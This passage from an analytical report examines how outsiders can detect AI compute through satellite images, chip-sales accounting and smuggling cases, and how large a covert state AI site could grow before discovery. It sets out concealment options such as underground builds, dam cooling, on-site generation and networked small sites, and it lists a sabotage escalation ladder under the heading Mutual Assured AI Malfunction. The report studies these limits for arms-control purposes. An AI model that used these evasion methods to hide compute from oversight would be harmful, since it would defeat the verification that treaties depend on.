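Even a perfect estimate of a site's compute doesn't show who is using it. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of Fairwater. AI companies' rental contracts with cloud companies are often secret, and satellite images may not reveal a change of tenant because the building can stay the same.

An analyst also cannot see how much of a site is being used to train models. The estimate for a 100-day run at Horinger assumes that Huawei would stop all other work there. If only a quarter of the chips took part, the total would drop to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports that the company means to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train on them. An analyst could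 not detect a later switch to training by looking at the site's cooling towers.

Power records don't reliably show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, and the chips get hot during both. Customer use falls at night while a training run continues, but an operator can fill the quiet hours with research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also describes a high, flat load as typical of data centers in general.

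The quality of the resulting model is even harder to infer from satellite images. A training run could fail in its last week, after using almost as much electricity as a successful one. An outsider would have to test the model, or talk to someone who had, to learn how good it is.

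## What chip sales and smuggling say about unseen computing power

More than half of the world's AI compute is in buildings that Epoch AI hasn't mapped. Analysts can still count the chips in those buildings without locating them, because every chip has a maker and most have a recorded buyer. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, the mapped sites held 5.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of March 2026, or 26% of a world total of 20.2 million. Analysts could assign about 78% of that total to named owners using sales figures and company disclosures.

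### The few companies that make AI chips

An AI chip has two main parts. A piece of silicon called a logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply it with data. A factory joins the two on a base with thousands of tiny wires, a step called advanced packaging.

*How to Catch a GPU* explains that very few companies can do any of this at the frontier. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and also dominates the packaging. Only South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM.

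A state would find it very hard to make frontier chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* considers a covert factory infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. The paper says such a factory might become possible if simpler chips were one day enough, but it would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

Most chip companies don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it starts from reported revenue and typical prices, then compares the result with the totals Nvidia has disclosed for its recent generations of chips. Most of the estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, and in March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A 10%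 error in the world total would equal the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than Colossus 2 has.

### What is left after the known owners

A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than the world has made, and it probably can't contain many that belong to Microsoft or Google without their knowledge. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to work out what that leaves:

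20.2 million H100e made − 15.7 million traced to named owners = 4.5 million H100e

These "chips" are counted in H100e, so the number of physical chips is smaller. One Nvidia B200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The other named owners, which it estimates separately, are xAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. Together, these seven companies account for the whole 15.7 million.

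| Owner | Compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

Most of the compute in the last row is untraced because nobody has a full list of the smaller buyers. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Many of them probably work on "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to build up their domestic AI industries. Such projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The row also includes Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100e. None of these owners is necessarily hiding anything. CoreWeave has its own row because it is publicly traded and has to disclose a great deal. At the end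 of 2024, it reported 250,000 chips and 360 MW.

Some of the chips aren't in a data center yet, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave "on the order of a million" H100e unaccounted for. If one project could gather all of that, it would have about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2. But the million is a judgment, and it is smaller than the likely error in the world total. It also leaves out known chips used in secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its data track who owns the chips, not who uses them. A named owner could therefore devote 200,000 chips to a secret purpose without changing the table.

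The figures are also getting old. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, which would bring the world total to at least 43 million. Even if the share with no named owner stayed the same, the remainder would grow from 4.5 million to about 9.6 million.

### Smuggling cases

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Smuggled chips make the accounting less reliable because their recorded buyers no longer have them. Epoch AI assumes that few smuggled chips came from the largest customers, so most of them appear in the table's last row even though they are in China.

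The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In 2026 the Justice Department charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but also allege that most of the servers ended up there. Epoch AI puts the full $2.5 billion at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, which is more than xAI used to train Grok 4.

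In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites, according to news reports that Epoch AI quotes. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e, though nobody has shown that they are in China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of owners who may have ties to China.

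C4ADS also looked for smuggling in public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million over three years, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth about 0.6% of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the flow, and the comparison suggests that public records miss nearly all of it.

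On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he hadn't believed that Megaspeed was doing so. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has better sales records than any outside analyst, so if it didn't notice the smuggling, those records evidently don't show where chips end up.

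### How analysts estimate the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined an estimate of the chips that leave legitimate sellers with an estimate of the chips for sale in China.

For the chips that leave legitimate sellers, Epoch AI added up the alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and then increased it to account for cases that nobody had discovered. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters detect. Epoch AI guessed 25%, partly because that is about the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80%. Suppose the alleged cases really came to 130,000 H100e:

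130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

With a detection rate of 10%, the same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million, and with 80%, about 160,000. Epoch AI's median estimate by this method was 530,000.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024. For most of the period, it assumed that each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use such sellers, its median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

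The two results agree fairly well. Epoch AI notes that averaging them gave a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two methods had unrelated errors, but some of the same cases appear in both.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent either. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sellers from that work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from the same 140,000 and reached 452,000 H100e through 2025. Its median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Super Micro charges became public, and another criminal case might raise it by as much again.

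### How much this weakens the case for visibility

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e is slightly more than the 615,000 that its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. So China may have received as much compute as a leading developer was using, with no public record of where it went. The claim that outsiders can see frontier compute is therefore too strong if it covers all the chips that could train a frontier model, but it is much better supported for the largest single sites.

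Much of the reported trade is in small lots, which would make it harder to assemble a big cluster. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order for 2,400 was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, though the broker still arranged it. ChinaTalk says that Nvidia wouldn't service a large smuggled cluster, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers could repair one.

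But Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. If those allegations are right, a single intermediary can move tens of thousands of chips, and some buyers may have received many of them. Investigators may also discover the smuggling late. The shipments that prosecutors describe most precisely took place in spring 2025, and the charges became public in 2026. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deals, but by then the buyer may have been using the chips for months.

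### Chinese chips and rented chips

ChinaTalk estimated the total compute available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on the compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same number.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
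| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Only the legal imports, about a sixth of the total, appear in foreign chipmakers' accounts as sales to China. Rented chips appear there as sales to the cloud companies that own them. Renting them is generally legal, and the largest projects are in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

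Chinese-made chips are a growing problem for this kind of counting. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, produced about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counted about 200,000 more H100e from smaller makers such as Alibaba and Cambricon. Epoch AI's ownership data leave those makers out, so the 20.2 million doesn't include their chips.

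Until recently, analysts could learn something about China's chip production from its foreign suppliers. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for one or two million Huawei chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year probably use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The rest can use memory made in China, and China's SMIC is replacing TSMC as the supplier of logic dies.

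Analysts will then have to estimate Huawei's output from what they know about Chinese factories. Epoch AI already does this by estimating how much HBM China can make, because HBM supply is currently the main limit on chip production.

The shortage also limits Huawei's output, which will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make about a million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of what Nvidia makes. But a million H100e is ten times what xAI used to train Grok 4, so a small part of Huawei's output could be enough for a large training run that doesn't appear in any foreign company's sales records.

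## How large a covert AI site could be

A government with a few hundred thousand unrecorded chips still has to house, power and cool them. Satellite images seem to become unreliable for detecting sites below about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. A state that worked to conceal a site could probably hide a larger one, though nobody has measured how much larger.

### A test on known sites

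In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested how well a computer program could pick out data centers in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the test and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to say much about small data centers. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to work anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten base their own 10 MW figure on this one test but don't give the number of larger sites in it. A perfect score on five sites would be much weaker evidence than a perfect score on fifty. They add that intelligence agencies may be able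 to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

Recognizing a data center is also easier than searching for one. Suppose a country has a million large buildings and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand. Analysts would have to check 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a single hidden site. This may partly explain why Epoch AI, which has to find sites before it can measure them, already has trouble with those below 100 MW.

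### Why small sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten considered four site sizes and assumed that each H100e needs about a kilowatt. The table's last column adds how long each site would take to train Grok 4 with its chips running at 40% of their peak rate.

| Compute (H100e) | Power | Cooling | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
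| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | 73 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | May escape detection | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 20 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Infeasible to detect | Infeasible to detect | 200 years |

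Smaller sites are harder to detect from their cooling because ordinary equipment can handle their heat. Arrays of cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of towers beside a small building is a strong hint that it contains computers, because computers are compact and few small buildings have towers. About 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, can hold 10,000 H100e. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

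A site with 1,000 H100e doesn't need cooling towers, because air-cooled chillers can handle a megawatt of heat. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have such chillers too. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container, with air conditioners like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but their pictures would still show only ordinary equipment. A state can also keep them out of its airspace.

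Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility would notice a customer using a steady 10 MW, but it would have other customers like that. By a 2023 estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW, and so do many smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. At 100 kilowatts, a hidden site would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Combining the two methods helps, because a building that looks like a warehouse from above may use far too much electricity for one.

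The sites that are hardest to find would also train models very slowly. A site with 10,000 H100e could train a model like GPT-4 in about a month, but it would need two years for Grok 4, and frontier models have advanced since then. Such a site would matter mainly if AGI needs very little compute, as Byrnes expects, or if it were one of many. The limit on a covert site's size depends on power rather than on the number of chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10 MW already supports 11,800 H100e, and better chips will keep raising that number.

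### What concealment costs and what it leaves behind

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and they are very uncertain about what a determined state could achieve. The main options differ in cost and in the evidence they leave.

A state could build underground or inside a military base. Digging takes time and money, and the excavated rock can show up in satellite images. Iran's plant at Fordow didn't stay secret, even though it is inside a mountain. An underground site also has to release its heat somewhere. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from its pumps and fans, but the builders can dampen these, and someone would have to suspect the location already to put a sensor there.

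A hydroelectric dam would solve several of these problems. A dam with a 100-meter drop has to pass about 1,100 cubic meters of water a second to generate a gigawatt. If the same water carried away a gigawatt of heat from the chips, it would warm by only about 0.2°C, which would be hard to notice in a river. But the grid would receive a gigawatt less than expected from the river's flow, and the state would have to give up that electricity or replace it. Construction, chip deliveries and staff would also leave traces.

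Generating electricity on the site keeps it out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward, and it will look less suspicious as more commercial data centers do the same. However, gas turbines turn only about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a gigawatt site would burn 2.5 GW of fuel, all of which would end up as heat. It would also need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries. The turbines themselves can be seen, and at Southaven, xAI's opponents photographed and counted them.

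A converted steel mill or smelter might need no new power line, because the grid already supplies it with hundreds of megawatts. The state would lose the plant's metal output, and an observer might notice that the plant had stopped receiving ore and had installed many chillers.

Many small sites could also work together on one training run. In the simplest arrangement, every site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites then average their changes, so that the copies stay the same. Ordinary training does this after every step, which is practical inside one building but much harder over long distances. Suppose the model consists of a trillion numbers of two bytes each, and the sites have lines that carry 100 gigabits per second. Sending one full set of changes takes almost three minutes:

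2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 160 seconds

If a step takes ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for the exchange. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Making the same exchange once every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, adds only about 3% to the training time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the project may need extra computation to get an equally good model.

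Linked sites also have to send some of the traffic between chips over long-distance lines, where foreign intelligence agencies could intercept it. In a single data center, that traffic never leaves the site. Encryption would hide the contents, but regular bursts of several terabytes between a cold-storage warehouse and a university would look odd to anyone monitoring both.

The cheapest option may be to use a publicly known data center, which would need no new building, power supply or cooling equipment. A tenth of Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in less than three months. The main cost is lost business, because chips training a secret model can't serve paying customers. The evidence would be inside the organization, in job schedules, network logs and what employees know. Under a treaty, only inspectors or monitoring equipment at the site would be likely to find it.

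### The claim about Beijing's military complex

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a large military complex near Beijing is probably a hardened command center, but may partly or even mainly conceal a data center campus for developing AGI. It argues that a covert AGI project would need a massive facility and that the complex could accommodate one.

The source acknowledges that a preliminary review by a non-specialist found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. It adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to conceal any evidence if it were committed to such a program. That is true, but it is equally true of every other military base in China, so it is no reason to suspect this one.

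A gigawatt of chips under the complex would need heavy power lines or its own power plant, and somewhere to release the heat. Specialists could look for signs of both in satellite images. Unless they find some, the claim is evidence only that a data center might fit. A data center there would be a case of hidden purpose, because outsiders already know where the complex is.

### How much compute China could divert

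A more useful estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a long scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It also wanted to know whether cheating would ruin such a treaty, and one branch of the story includes a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

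A supplement on covert projects assumes that China prepares well, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It puts the chance that the true figure falls within this range at 80%.

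People discussing the scenario also quote two other figures for the covert project, 500,000 and 1.5 million H100e. All three fit together once the percentages become numbers of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029:

0.1% × 200 million = 200,000 H100e

1.4% × 200 million = 2.8 million H100e

The two figures, 500,000 and 1.5 million, are 0.25% and 0.75% of the total, so both are within the range. The 1.5 million is a median estimate of what China could divert, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project. The 500,000 is the assumed size of the covert project in the story. A smaller figure is reasonable there because a project that takes fewer chips is less likely to be detected.

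These numbers come from a 2029 scenario in which the world has nearly five times its current compute. If the same percentages applied to the roughly 43 million H100e expected by the end of 2026, China could divert between 43,000 and 600,000.

China may already have enough smuggled chips for a project of that size. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, more than the covert project has in the story. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly 1.1 to 1.8 million H100e, judging by the efficiency of xAI's two Memphis sites. But Chinese companies are presumably using most of those chips for ordinary business, in many places. To use them for a covert project, the government would have to take them from companies that would miss them and keep those companies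 quiet.

### The size of the hidden site

Horinger has 81,000 H100e running on 170 MW of IT power, or about 476 H100e per megawatt. At that efficiency, the covert project in the story would need about a gigawatt:

500,000 H100e ÷ 476 H100e per MW ≈ 1,050 MW

This is about six times what Huawei was running at Horinger in August 2026. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the project would need only about 420 MW, so a state that could get the newest Nvidia chips would have much less to hide. A project with 1.5 million H100e would need 3.2 GW, or 1.3 GW with the more efficient chips.

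A gigawatt campus above ground would be very hard to hide. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye could see from satellite images that whole villages had disappeared to make room for data centers. A state could instead split the project into sites of less than 10 MW, which satellites might miss, but at Horinger's efficiency it would need at least 105 of them. Even if each site had only a 2% chance of discovery in a given year, independently of the others, somebody would probably find at least one:

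1 − 0.98^105 ≈ 88%

Finding one site wouldn't reveal the other 104, but it would give foreign agencies a good reason to look for them. The agencies would also know what the buildings looked like and perhaps who had supplied the equipment. A few medium-sized sites inside existing factories or bases might therefore be safer than one campus or a hundred small buildings.

### Why a covert project might fall behind

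With 500,000 H100e in 2029, the covert project would have somewhat less compute than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, which is about 200 times as much as the covert project would have. If ten companies shared that half equally, each would have about twenty times as much as the project.

Plan A treats compute as a key driver of AI progress, partly because researchers need it to test their ideas. The plan would make all AI research public, so a covert project could copy better algorithms but not the data centers that open developers build. Plan A therefore limits research on algorithms and has open developers improve their models mainly by adding chips. If the treaty also tracked every new chip from the factory, the covert project would be limited to the chips it had diverted at the start, while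 the open developers kept adding more.

A successful covert project would also have to turn its AI into power over other countries. If that meant building robots, drones and new chip factories, foreign satellites would detect the construction and rivals might bomb it, so secrecy would protect the project only until it started using its AI this way.

The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory in its scenario, because the project would have to both stay undetected and advance quickly enough. The group concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. One reader of its blog objected that China might want the deal simply to slow the United States down, and could run a covert project on the side and gain something even if that project failed. The group's conclusion seems too quick, because it also depends on what China would lose if it were caught. A project with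 a 5% chance of success might still appeal to a government that expected only a diplomatic protest.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* lists covert projects among the major risks of a slowdown but ranks the collapse of the deal higher. The discovery of a hidden site could also cause that collapse.

### Why it could still be dangerous

A project can be far behind the frontier and still have a great deal of compute. Running at 40% of their peak rate for 100 days, 500,000 H100e could do about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost seven times what xAI used to train Grok 4. By 2029 developers will probably know how to get much more out of each operation than they did in 2025. If training an AI that could do most AI research took no more compute than this, a covert project could build one and then use it to catch up.

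A covert team could also spend the eleven years until 2040 on research the treaty restricts, while open developers deliberately held back under Plan A. The authors expect that lie detectors and better ways of checking what chips are doing would expose any covert project by then. They think somebody would very likely detect a project this large even without those tools, though they are less sure of that.

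A much more efficient algorithm would make the comparison with the open frontier less relevant. One reader discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario cited Byrnes and predicted that researchers would probably find and publish a method that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. By one rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. An H100 does about twice that, so the covert project would have the raw computing power of about a million brains. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware a brain-like AI needs, the project would have far more than enough.

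Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on working at a large scale, so a small team would be unlikely to find such a method. That fits the history of deep learning so far, but this history is weaker evidence about a method nobody has found yet. The covert team could also use the method if somebody else discovered and published it.

The first reader wanted governments to restrict publication, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. A third participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and each could secretly run many superintelligent systems that needed little hardware. The deal would survive only if both governments feared the technology enough to leave it alone, even though neither could check on the other.

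The danger from a hidden site also depends on how much compute everyone else has. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide a cluster of up to 100,000 H100e. Under Plan A, a cluster of that size would be 0.05% of the world's total in 2029 and would give its owner little advantage. Some people prefer a stricter treaty that would dismantle the chip factories and most existing chips. If everyone else complied with that treaty, the same cluster could make its owner the world's leading AI power.

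## What visible sites tell intelligence agencies, and what they expose

Governments can learn a lot about a rival's computing power from its visible data centers, but the same information helps anyone who wants to attack them.

### What Horinger tells an analyst about China

In November 2026 Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's Horinger campus had about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. Colossus 2 then grew, so by the end of the month the figure was about 5.5%.

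An analyst can safely infer that Horinger could not support a training run close to the largest that Colossus 2 could do in the same time, because even at the top of Cottier and Bye's range it has less than a tenth of the compute. An analyst can also reasonably conclude that no other single site in China could support such a run. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. One is the data center company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts its compute at 123,000 H100e, about 8% of Colossus 2's.

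China probably has more than 7% as much compute as the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100e, roughly a fifth of what the five biggest American owners have. Horinger holds only about 3% of that total. More than a third is in other countries, where photographs of China would not show it. This overseas compute may grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, forecasts that it will reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027.

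The comparison is even less informative about models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention an estimate by two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI capabilities. A developer with a smaller site can train for longer, rent chips abroad or use better algorithms.

### The earliest date of a larger training run

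Construction takes long enough that an agency can forecast a site's growth a year or more ahead. According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. A fourth should open this December, bringing the site to 104,000 H100e. In August only one building besides the fourth was under construction. Earlier buildings at the site took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and a similar building elsewhere took about 550 days, so Epoch AI expects the new one to open in February 2028. Between December and then, Horinger can't grow much unless Huawei replaces the chips in the existing buildings.

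An agency can also estimate when a rival could first finish a much larger training run. Take a run of 10^28 FLOP, which is twenty times the compute behind Grok 4 and about what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to have 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. If every chip worked on the run at 40% of its peak rate, it would take just over a year:

10^28 FLOP ÷ (388,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 33 million seconds, or 377 days

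The run at Ulanqab would finish between July and October 2028, but that is the earliest date only if the agency knows about every large site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of IT power would support 476,000 H100e, which could do the same run in 307 days. If the full gigawatt were running today, the run could finish in October 2027, about a year earlier than at Ulanqab.

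The site probably isn't full, because filling it would take more than half of the compute Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Cottier and Bye also found no Chinese site with nearly that much compute in operation. Still, a single report about one building could change the forecast by a year.

Comparing sites can also show what is holding a rival back. Horinger has 476 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2, and about a quarter of the racks in Horinger's district are reportedly empty. This suggests that China is short of good chips rather than electricity. Epoch AI's supply estimates support this. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. By 2028 it will have only 11 times as much, but it will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three times now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply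 of memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

A U.S. decision to allow chip exports could change this forecast much faster than new construction could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 is as fast as an H100, these exports would more than double ChinaTalk's total for Chinese companies.

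### What intelligence agencies can add

Only a few governments used to be able to measure a foreign site from orbit, but Epoch AI's record of the Horinger site draws on seven high-resolution commercial images. Published estimates like this also help governments, because an official can show one to an ally or a legislature without revealing how good the government's own satellites are. But even a small state with no satellites of its own can buy the same images.

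Intelligence agencies have a bigger advantage in finding out what a site is for and what its models can do. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance is "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab. The reported plan for DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia came from people familiar with the project. According to TechNode, they also told reporters that DeepSeek was aiming for gigawatt scale. An agent inside either company, or an intercepted message, could show who was using the chips and whether they were training a model. Someone with access to the company's network might be able to test the model.

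China may find this easier than the United States does. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that American laboratories have remarkably poor security, while Chinese ones have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Foreign agencies can study the many models that Chinese developers release openly, but they can't be sure that these are the developers' best.

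The US government publishes only totals for its intelligence budget, so the public can't tell how much it spends on tracking foreign AI. Bostrom's impression in 2014 that agencies weren't looking very hard is probably out of date. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rivals' technology is part of these agencies' job, even when the stakes are low. However, senior American policymakers said DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised them, so the agencies' efforts at the time weren't enough.

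### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think it is useful for rivals to be able to find and attack each other's sites. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that if a rival were close to building superintelligence, a government would want to sabotage the project before it was finished. The rival might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other countries. If every government expects to be sabotaged, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

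The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without provoking a devastating one in return. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to agree on an escalation ladder so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The first two columns below summarize their example, and the third adds what an attacker would most need to know.

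| Step | Examples | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages, hacking phones | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | How the project's software and networks work |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center or its power plant, deleting code | Which systems the site depends on |
| Physical attack | Striking the data center or its power plant | Where the site is |
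| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centers, threatening other assets | Where the rival is vulnerable |

Satellite images help most with the physical attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. They say spying on most companies would take only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. But threats of force make the milder steps more credible, and those threats depend on the targets being large, fragile buildings in known places.

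A government could try to avoid this exposure by putting its data center deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the project during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to agree not to build such sites, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and inspected, so that governments wouldn't have to rely only on spies. The cost argument is strongest for the largest sites. They acknowledge that smaller underground sites are much easier to cool. A site of 85 MW is already enough to match the compute behind Grok 4.

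For states, deciding when to attack a data center is harder than finding it. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors, but satellite images can't show whether this is happening.

### Objections to MAIM

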